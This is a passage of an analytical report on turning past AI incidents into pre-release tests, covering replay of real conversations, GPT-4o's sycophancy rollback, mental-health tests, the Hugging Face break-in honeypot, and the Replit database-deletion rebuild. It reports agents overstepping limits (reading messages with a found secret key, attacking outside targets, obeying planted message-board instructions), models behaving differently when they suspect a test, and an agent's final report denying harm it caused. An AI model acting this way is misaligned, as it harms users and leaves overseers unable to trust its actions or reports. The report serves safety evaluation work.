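OpenAI says it could not expect replay, in these experiments, to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure far rarer than that can still harm many people when a model has hundreds of millions of users, as the earlier calculation for rare events showed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) proposes making deliberately unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful responses more often, and using them to estimate how often the real model would do so. This method needs far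 fewer samples, but people still have to choose which requests to test.

### Recognisable tests and coding agents

Models seldom recognise replay as a test, which gives it an advantage over hand-written tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from real use or from an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test. A test based on an incident report could easily be as recognisable as those traditional tests, so a candidate that passes it may have behaved well because it recognised the situation as artificial.

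Coding agents are harder to replay because they change files and contact other systems. An unreleased model with real access could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. When the imitating model had no extra information, a judge comparing real and simulated continuations side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. With access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and examples of past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

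OpenAI has used this version of replay on later models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Many of the old failures evidently still occurred, but less often. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a service's secret access key and used it to read internal messages without permission.

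Although Astra's total was lower, the monitor flagged it more often than Sol for searching for login details. A developer that assumed every old failure had become rarer would have given this failure too little attention.

The trend between models has not been steady either. In a similar replay, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though almost always in minor ways. OpenAI then reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model attempted actions users had not asked for, though at low absolute rates. The improvement came only with Astra, so extending the trend from one pair of models to the next would have given the wrong prediction.

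Astra's replays were also less convincing than the earlier ones. The judge chose the simulated version in 42.6% of comparisons. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original sessions, which came from several models. The gap between Astra and Sol in serious misbehaviour stayed about the same when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model voiced such a suspicion. This is somewhat reassuring, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

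### Old public conversations

The volunteered chats in WildChat are conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed them with models released two or three years later.

The old chats in WildChat predicted failures better than the researchers had expected. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough for a rough estimate of which failures are common, but not for choosing between two similar models.

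Messages from WildChat even revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use. The people who wrote them had never used GPT-5.1, and the bug that caused the hacking did not exist yet. Old requests can therefore expose a new failure even when the old models' answers contained no sign of it.

Sheahan and Carroll linked six of their categories of misbehaviour, including made-up facts and false claims to have finished a task, to tools and longer tasks. Their prediction errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the other categories. WildChat contains few conversations that involve tools or longer tasks. About two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

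Outside researchers also cannot usually read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for deceptive and similar misbehaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for hidden uncertainty, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

A small company can therefore test a candidate model on realistic requests without having any users of its own. It would need another source of tests for agents.

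### From one company's models to another's

There is little evidence on whether a failure in one company's model predicts the same failure in a competitor's. OpenAI's forecasts all concern its own models, which share much of their training and are used in the same product. Williams and colleagues do not know whether WildChat, which consists of old ChatGPT conversations, would predict failures in other companies' models as well, and they encourage those companies to find out.

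Sheahan and Carroll come closest to a comparison between companies. They had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response contained any misbehaviour. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

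This suggests that a model that behaves badly in ordinary chats also tends to do so in Petri's scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll also offer the less interesting explanation that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults. Under either explanation, the result concerns how much each model misbehaves in total. It does not show that a particular failure in one company's model makes the same failure more likely in another's. The judge was also an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

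Some failures have appeared at more than one company, such as the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's security tests. In both cases, the models had a security task and a route to outside systems, which probably explains the break-ins more than any similarity in training does.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made a similar comparison when it evaluated Astra for OpenAI. It based the test on recent attacks by AI models on real software projects, and simulated a difficult security task in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they prohibited using it.

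Astra often remarked that the environment might be simulated, so it may have attacked only because it thought nothing was real. The institute was wary of this explanation because, in other companies' incidents, models had wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then gone beyond the limits of their task. The institute had not yet established whether Astra would make the same mistake and was running further experiments.

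These cases are weak evidence of how often failures carry over, because they became known only when models failed. Few companies would announce that their model had faced the same situation and behaved well. A fair test would give other companies' models the tasks that one company's model had failed, and compare the results with those for ordinary tasks. Nobody appears to have published such a test for specific failures.

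In the meantime, the best way for a developer to decide whether a competitor's failure is a risk for its own model is to look at the cause. Any company's model might invent a rule when it answers questions for a business and lacks the information. Calculator hacking came from a bug in OpenAI's training, so another developer has little reason to expect it unless its own training also rewards tool use regardless of whether the tool helps.

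## Cases in which a past harm changed later tests

OpenAI has added tests after several harms and has published enough detail for outsiders to compare its testing before and after. There is much less evidence that companies add tests in response to other companies' failures.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the new version praised virtually any idea and supported delusions, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff had noticed a problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night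 and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, but also with questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model at length in what they called "vibe checks". OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version.

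OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but neither had led to a required test for new versions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec already had a section on avoiding sycophancy. During the vibe checks, some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", though several were more concerned about its tone and style. The trial users liked it, and OpenAI decided to trust them over the testers.

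The trial was badly suited to catching sycophancy, because people often enjoy being agreed with. The same preference had probably helped to cause the problem. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was possible, but the incident gave it a reason to measure it. Afterwards the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as possible grounds for stopping a release, even if user trials went well. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

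In the system card for GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy. Neither the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) nor the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists a sycophancy test in its contents. OpenAI may still run one without publishing the results, but outsiders cannot tell from these cards whether the improvement lasted.

### Tests for users in distress

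OpenAI wrote after the rollback that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*, OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful-death suit over a US teenager and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. More suits followed, and in February 2026 OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reported that a court had joined a number of them into one proceeding in California and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more.

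A developer can test for an alleged harm before a court decides who was responsible. OpenAI already had tests for self-harm, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) reported results for two new tests. The mental-health test covers conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional-reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports the company's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened attachment, which would have been more than a million people.

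OpenAI built both tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. It then ran them on two versions of ChatGPT's default model. It had released the first, from August, without these tests, and had trained the second, from October, with advice from more than 170 mental-health experts. The scores below give the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules.

| Published | Models compared | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
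|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, August → October | 27.3% → 92.6% | 50.7% → 97.6% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 Instant (October) → GPT-5.1 Instant | 94.4% → 88.3% | 98.6% → 94.5% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking → GPT-5.4 Thinking | 97.5% → 98.5% | 95.3% → 98.5% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) → GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% → 98.1% | 98.9% → 96.1% |

Readers can compare the two models' scores within a row, but not scores from different rows. The August 2025 model, for example, scored 50.7% on emotional reliance in October's publication and 68.8% in November's. OpenAI warns that its graders, test conversations and policies change over time.

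The October gain is very large, but the conversations were chosen for their difficulty and software graded the answers. Human reviewers found a smaller improvement. The Decoder reports that external experts examined more than 1,800 responses and that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than the older GPT-4o.

The improvement also took time to reach OpenAI's other models. The October update applied to the default model. In November, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored only 68.4% on the mental-health test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). Its predecessor had scored 46.6%.

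By then the two tests, for mental health and emotional reliance, were part of the review before every release, but a worse score did not necessarily block a release. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October model on both, and OpenAI released it and promised to investigate. Early measurements in real use suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the emotional-reliance score fell from 81.2% to 78.5%, but measurements from real conversations showed an improvement with high confidence. OpenAI explains that the test conversations are close to a worst case. They are typically very long and already contain bad replies from older models.

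In early 2026 OpenAI replaced these fixed conversations with simulated ones. Another model plays a user in distress, and the conversation changes depending on how the candidate model replies. Graders check every reply instead of only the last. OpenAI made the change partly because models were getting near-perfect scores on older tests, and partly because some problems appear only over a long exchange. For example, a chatbot could gradually come to share a user's delusion even if each of its replies would pass a test on its own.

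In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on OpenAI's self-harm test in the new format, compared with 96.7% for the model it was replacing. The share of replies that broke the rules had tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. A trial with real users showed no increase in bad responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, so OpenAI released the model and said that it would look into why the results disagreed. This was a reasonable use of both kinds of evidence, but it resembles the decision over GPT-4o, when a good user trial also outweighed a warning. Unlike the GPT-4o trial, the 2026 trial measured the harm itself and not just whether users were satisfied. However, bad responses about self-harm are so rare that a small trial could easily miss an increase.

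The same publication included OpenAI's first separate test results for users under 18, about a year after the Raines filed their suit. GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest score was 80.8%, on eating disorders. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for teenagers and on all three simulated tests of distress. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change on the tests of distress.

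None of these scores measures how often the harms occur. OpenAI estimated that with deployment simulation, but those estimates are also hard to compare across releases. In March it estimated that 2.7 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses would break its mental-health rules, half the rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In July it put the rate at about 30 in 100,000 for GPT-5.5 and forecast a fall to about 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the March and July estimates are comparable, such responses became about 11 times as common between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Much of that increase could come from changes in measurement, because OpenAI had significantly changed its simulation software and considered even its earlier estimates for GPT-5.5 unusable for comparison.

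### Tests written after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in an incident that centered on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI then wrote a new test that offers a similar temptation. Staff took the hardest problems and hid a second flag outside the assigned target, in the software that runs the exercise, as a trap that security specialists call a honeypot. A well-behaved model should leave the second flag alone, even if its legitimate attempts keep failing.

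At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in Astra's training but had not built training exercises to imitate this test. Astra's result is therefore some evidence that the training carried over to a new situation.

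It is less clear how far this carried over. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Astra still attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, so a model can evidently pass the test written after an incident and fail a closely related one.

OpenAI's investigation of the break-in had also described unexpected communication between agents, so staff built a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. In runs where the model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, GPT-6 Sol did so 11% of the time, and Astra never did. GPT-6 Sol had completely ignored the honeypot, so it would have looked as safe as Astra if OpenAI had drawn only the honeypot test from the incident.

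Smaller failures have also led to tests. OpenAI kept checking for calculator hacking after GPT-5.1. It also replays conversations in which users pointed out a factual error, to see whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the original one. Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat the original errors.

### Learning from another company's failure

In 2026, Anthropic searched old logs of its security tests because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. This is the clearest case of one developer acting on another's incident, but Anthropic was looking for harm that had already happened. A new pre-release test would have been stronger evidence of learning.

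The two companies had also tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic tested for sycophancy and found some in every model from both companies except OpenAI's o3. The timing suggests that this was a response to the GPT-4o update, but Anthropic had been publishing research on sycophancy since well before then and might have run the same tests anyway.

People outside AI companies can also use a harm linked to one company's model to test another's. In 2026 a small evaluation group, teloslab, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano with 58 single prompts and eight scripted conversations. One of the conversations was based on the Gavalas case, a lawsuit over a death that the family blames on Google's chatbot Gemini. The group says that Nano reproduced the pattern, though not the incident itself. This is weak evidence about Nano, since the group used its own scoring system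 and only one scenario came from the case. But it shows that a public account of a harm can contain enough detail for someone without access to the original model to write a test.

### Grok and the limits of precedent

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks in public replies on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said a change to the code around the model had made Grok liable to echo users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had posted racist messages on the same network nine years earlier, after users fed it such material.

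xAI also had a more recent warning in May 2025, when someone at the company changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI promised stricter review of such changes, but two months later another change to Grok's instructions caused a worse failure.

Testing the underlying model before release would not have been enough in either case, because the fault came later. A developer that had learned from Tay would show the complete bot a thread of extremist posts, check whether its reply adopted their views, and repeat the test whenever anyone changed the instructions. OpenAI similarly wrote after GPT-4o that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch".

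Around the start of 2026, X users used Grok to sexualise photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. Sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift had spread on X in January 2024, a prominent precedent for this harm. xAI first limited Grok's image tool on X to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

Someone at xAI had very likely thought of this risk. The company had already offered a "spicy" mode for sexual content, so it had at least considered how permissive its image tools should be. Outsiders do not know whether xAI tested for edits of real people and accepted the result, or never tested for them. If it accepted the result, a better record of past incidents would not have helped, because xAI had already identified the risk.

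### Separating the effect of a test from other changes

The order of events does not prove that an incident caused a new test. OpenAI announced at GPT-5's launch, earlier in the same month as the Raine lawsuit, that it was working on better measures of mental and emotional distress. The lawsuit therefore cannot have started that work, though it may have sped it up or led OpenAI to assign more staff to it. Reports of earlier harms, including the GPT-4o episode, are more plausible causes. The evidence of a causal link is stronger for the honeypot test, which OpenAI says it developed following the Hugging Face incident.

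Newer models often improve for reasons unrelated to a new test, so a better score on it does not prove that the test made the model safer. OpenAI's October 2025 figures allow a rough check because they compare the same two models in 13 categories. On the new tests, failures fell by 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance. They fell by 44% and 47% on the two self-harm tests, which were older but also covered a priority of the update. In the nine categories unrelated to distress, the median fall was only about 26%. General improvement therefore explains only a small part of the gain on the new tests.

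Some of the remaining gain probably comes from how OpenAI chose the test conversations. A set made from one model's failures focuses on that model's weak points, so a successor with different weak points will do better on it even if it is no safer overall. OpenAI acknowledges a strong form of this effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It had other models write prompts to defeat earlier versions of GPT. On the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3%, and OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected. A fairer comparison would add conversations chosen because the new model fails them.

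Training on conversations very similar to those in the test can also produce a good score without much wider benefit. Developers can guard against this by using some incidents only for testing. OpenAI did something like this for the jailbreak prompts, half of which came from a program it had not used to generate training data.

Harms that a test prevented are hard to observe. If a sycophancy test had stopped a bad update in 2026, users would not have noticed and no incident database would have recorded it. The absence of another public scandal is poor evidence that this happened, because OpenAI may have trained its later models differently. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing cases in which a test based on a past incident made them delay or retrain a candidate model. System cards mostly describe released versions, so they seldom include failures that such tests caught earlier.

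## Turning the map into a test plan

A risk map lists and ranks harms, but testers still have to turn each entry into a test they can run on the candidate model. They also have to divide their time between testing for known harms and looking for new ones.

### From a report to a test

The most detailed published method, described in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Farsight's), rebuilds reported agent failures as offline tests. In one of the cases, from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything.

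The first step is to check that each incident report is accurate. The team corrected 76 of 253 incident records, usually for a wrong number, date or model name, and found two that conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

The builder then recovers the conditions. In the Replit case, the task was to fix a bug in a demo application, and the software's automatic tests used the same database as the live website. An agent that ran those tests to check its fix would wipe the live records. That sentence states the failure mechanism, and it is specific enough to be wrong. If it is right, removing the shared database should remove the harm:

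effect of the hazard = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

Wang and colleagues measured this difference with a control in which the automatic tests use a temporary database and everything else stays the same. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The test should include only rules, warnings and pressures that the report mentions, because any others could change the agent's decision. An ordinary way of doing the task also has to lead to the hazard, because otherwise a pass wouldn't show that the agent avoids it.

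The next step is to write variants that keep the mechanism but change the details. For the Replit case, a tester might write a scenario in which a clean-up script empties a folder linked to customers' files, or one in which a trial mailing goes to the real subscriber list. In both, a routine check affects something live. Changing only the names in the original would not be enough. In Wang and colleagues' results, 75% of the variation in harm rates came from differences between the rebuilt cases, and only 18% from differences between types of root cause. A model that passes one test of a mechanism may therefore fail another.

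Variants also expose shallow fixes. Across the five models in the study, agents caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions (4%) when a safeguard such as a list of permitted actions was in place. When the team reworked some of the cases so that the same harmful action took a form the safeguard did not recognise, agents caused harm in 98 of 352 sessions (28%).

The choice of grader depends on the harm. For agents, a program can inspect the database, files and sent mail after each run. The grader should not rely on the agent's account of what it did, since Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Encouragement of self-harm can't be detected this way, so a person or another model has to judge the reply, and the tester should first check that judge against examples labelled by experts.

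The tester also needs a threshold, which should depend on the purpose of the test. Suppose the purpose is to decide whether a hazard causes the harm, and an agent runs 15 times with the hazard and 15 times without it. If the control runs are all clean, three failures with the hazard could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.11), while four would just pass the usual 5% level. For a release decision, one deleted database is enough to show that the candidate can do it. A clean result is weaker evidence, because zero failures in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 20%. By the 3/n rule, a developer needs about 300 clean runs to rule out a rate above 1%. The developer should fix the number of runs and the consequence of failing in advance, since an unwelcome result is easy to explain away afterwards.

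Finally, the testers withhold some variants from the people who train the model. These should differ from the shared variants in setting, not just in wording. If a candidate model fails 2% of the shared variants and 15% of the hidden ones, it has probably learned the shared cases without learning to avoid the mechanism.

This conversion is less reliable than it looks. Another AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents as tests without seeing the team's versions. The two versions gave the same result, whether the incident recurred or not, for only six of the 11. Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because each test had only about three runs in which the hazard was present. Even so, a developer should have more than one person or model build the tests for its most serious harms.

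### RealHarm and other tests built from incidents

Developers can also use tests that others have built. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites. It kept only text conversations that had credible evidence, such as a screenshot, and for which the exact wording, or a significant part of it, was public. Only 68 qualified, including one with Microsoft's Tay. For each, GPT-4o drafted a version with the chatbot's mistake corrected, and the researchers edited it by hand, which gave them a safe version to compare with the unsafe original.

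They then checked whether existing safeguards would have caught the failures. They tested ten moderation systems and guardrails, which are programs that screen messages for harmful content, and three general language models instructed to do the same. The table shows a selection.

| System | Unsafe conversations caught (of 68) | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
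| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 8 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

The paper's false-positive percentages divide false alarms by all alarms instead of by all safe conversations, so the counts are more useful. The paper lists LLM Guard's rate as 40%, but LLM Guard flagged 35 of the 68 safe conversations, or 51%.

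Many of the failures contained nothing that a filter for hateful or violent language would detect. Misinformation and fabrication made up over a third of the reviewed incidents, and a filter cannot detect a made-up refund rule without access to the real one. Some of the catches may also be accidental, because when a system read one message at a time, flagging the user's message counted as catching the conversation.

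The general models did much better, but they had the advantage of reading whole conversations, with instructions that listed hazard categories the researchers had derived from the same incidents. GPT-4o had also drafted the safe replies. These systems all date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are little evidence of how current safeguards perform.

Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark. They also chose cases that harmed the company running the chatbot, nearly 90% of which concerned the company's reputation, so a customer who quietly followed bad advice would not appear. The collection is more useful as a source of test inputs. A tester can send the users' messages to a candidate model and let it write its own replies, which tests the candidate instead of a filter.

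Newer collections vary in how much testers can learn from them about a candidate model. *RiskNet* (2026) gathers news reports in several languages, but its benchmarks measure how well software matches and classifies the reports. Wang and colleagues describe two projects, Chronicle and Squidbrake, that rerun parts of recorded agent failures, but neither has a new model make the decision again.

Wang and colleagues' own benchmark does require this. It contains 108 tests based on 96 incidents. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. The team's headline figure is that it reproduced the harm in 89% of the tests, but this includes results from older or weaker models and from tests that the team changed after they had failed. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm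 in 57 of the 108 tests (53%).

Famous incidents may already be in a model's training data. When three models were shown the opening of each test, they named the right incident for only 12 of the 108. The harm recurred in seven of those 12 and in 48 of the other 96, so recognising a case does not seem to have done much to prevent the harm.

### Ranking the harms

With more possible tests than time, a developer needs an order. One simple rule is:

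priority = severity × chance of carry-over × share not already covered by tests

Severity runs from 1 to 5. The chance of carry-over measures transferability as the probability that the candidate could cause the harm under similar conditions. The last factor is the share of the harm's known variants that existing tests don't cover. All the numbers in the table, including the incident counts, are invented.

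| Harm | Severity | Carry-over | Not covered | Priority | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with fraud | 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.68 | 40 |
| Agent damages outside systems | 5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 4 |
| Encouraging self-harm | 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 12 |

Fraud ranks first by both incident count and the formula. Incident count would put self-harm second and agents last, but the formula swaps those two, mainly because the developer already has tests for most kinds of self-harm conversation. Self-harm's low score means only that new tests for it would add less, not that the harm is minor or that the developer can drop the old tests.

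The order also changes during testing. Once testers have written enough fraud tests to cut the uncovered share from 0.7 to 0.3, fraud's score falls to 0.72 and agents move to the top. A developer should recalculate the scores after each batch instead of allocating the whole budget based on the first set.

The number of existing tests is a poor measure of coverage. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares 487 records of agent-related events with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 test cases. By the researchers' mapping, the suite covers only three of the registry's 12 types of system. Every test case involves an attacker, but the registry contains 92 failures without one, 87 of which did real harm. A company that ran all 1,054 cases would still have no test for a failure like Replit's. The researchers work for a company that sells agent-security products, but readers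 can check the comparison because InjecAgent's cases are public.

Carry-over is the most uncertain input. In the example, the agent risk ranks above fraud if its carry-over rises from 0.3 to just above 0.42, and below self-harm if it falls under 0.225. In Wang and colleagues' 108 tests, all five models caused harm in 18 and at least one did in 57, so any one model repeated between 17% and 53% of the incidents. Using those two values as the carry-over would give the agent risk a priority of 0.67 or 2.11, placing it last or first. The tests cover many kinds of agent failure, so this range is only a rough guide. A few trial runs on the candidate would reduce the uncertainty more than a long debate about the estimate.

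The formula also leaves out how many people the harm would reach. A failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations gets the same score as one that happens once in ten million. A developer with good deployment records can multiply the score by prevalence. Public incident counts cannot replace prevalence, because they depend heavily on which harms get reported.

### Why severity scores do not multiply

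Multiplying severity scores assumes that level 5 is exactly 1.67 times as bad as level 3, but the scores are ranks, so they show only that level 5 is worse. Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that such scales let people order things but not add or multiply them.

Suppose the developer decides that each level is twice as bad as the one below and relabels the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The order of the levels stays the same.

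| Harm | Priority with levels 1 to 5 | Priority with doubling levels |
|---|---|---|
| Help with fraud | 1.68 | 2.24 |
| Agent damages outside systems | 1.20 | 3.84 |
| Encouraging self-harm | 0.90 | 2.88 |

Fraud drops from first to last, although nobody has changed their mind about which harms are worse.

Failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method, scores each danger by multiplying ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) finds that two dangers with the same score can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost 1,000. In radiotherapy, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) warns that a higher score need not mean a higher risk, particularly when a harm is severe but rare. Damage to outside systems by an agent may well be a harm of this kind.

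Ranks can mislead even without multiplication. Krisper compares a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour with a leak of ten pounds once a week. The weekly leak ranks as worse in an American military risk table, even though the smaller, more frequent leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week.

Krisper recommends estimating real quantities, with ranges for the uncertainty. This works for money or fuel, but a developer comparing fraud with suicide still has to make a moral judgement, which it can at least state openly. With the carry-over and coverage figures above, agent damage should come before fraud if a typical case of agent damage is more than 0.56/0.24, or about 2.3, times as bad as a typical case of fraud. Colleagues can argue about that ratio more usefully than about whether a harm is a 4 or a 5. It also makes sense to run some tests for every harm at the top level, whatever its score.

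### Dividing the effort

The formula ranks harms already on the map. A developer must also decide how much effort to put into repeating tests for known harms, sampling ordinary use, and searching for failures that nobody has listed.

Repeat tests are cheap, and they check for harms that have happened before. A full run of Wang and colleagues' benchmark costs between $0.54 and $47 per model. A company also has little excuse for releasing a model with a failure it already knew how to test for. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a fixed set of important cases, including past failures, whenever the model, its instructions or its document collection changes. Any of these changes can undo an earlier fix.

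Sampling ordinary use is valuable because the testers do not choose the questions. The replays by Williams and colleagues showed that it can also estimate how often users will encounter a failure, which the other two approaches cannot do. However, it is weak on rare harms.

Open-ended search is meant to find harms that appear in neither the incident record nor the logs. After Tay's failure, a Microsoft executive wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) opens with that admission and describes a way to automate the search. One language model writes thousands of test messages, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the bad answers. Among other things, the search found that a chatbot inappropriately gave users real phone numbers, including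 those of hospitals and suicide hotlines, which few people would have put on a risk map. But the classifier misses failures it has no way of recognising, so people still need to read unusual answers.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, provides one prominent example of giving precedent a fixed weight. Its 2026 list of the ten most important security risks for applications built on language models gave a weight of 75% to a survey of about 29 practitioners and 25% to incident data. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared the survey ranking with the incident ranking, using 6,639 incidents. The chance-corrected agreement between them was only 0.20, and the 90% interval, from −0.16 to 0.57, includes zero, which would mean agreement no better than chance.

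Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked twelfth in the incident data. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. Lambros and Wilson suggest that successful attacks are rare in the record partly because companies defend against them. Misinformation ranked second in the incident data but thirteenth among practitioners, partly because the data included many deepfakes that did not exploit any weakness in a language model.

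The 25% is a judgement about how far to trust noisy data. Nobody has shown that it predicts later harm better than 10% or 50% would. It determines the order of the list but not how many hours testers spend on each risk, so a risk near the top may need very few if good tests already exist.

For a single release, it makes more sense to divide the effort by what has changed. As an illustration, suppose a developer has 100 staff-days. If the candidate is a close successor for the same users, the developer might put 15 days into repeat tests, 55 into ordinary use and 30 into open-ended search. If the candidate is its first model that can make payments, a split of 15, 20 and 65 would be more sensible, because the old conversations contain few payments. Repeat tests get a small share in both cases because they take little time to run, not because they matter less. The developer should use precedent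 to decide which tests are mandatory, but those tests need not take up most of the time.

The developer can adjust the split as results come in. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, helps to judge whether a search is still likely to find new kinds of failure. If testers have found 200 failures and 30 of them are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly 30/200, or 15%. With only two such failures, the chance is about 1%, and the time would be better spent on a different method. The estimate applies only to the search that produced the failures, so a different kind of tester might still find new kinds immediately.

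### How the method fails

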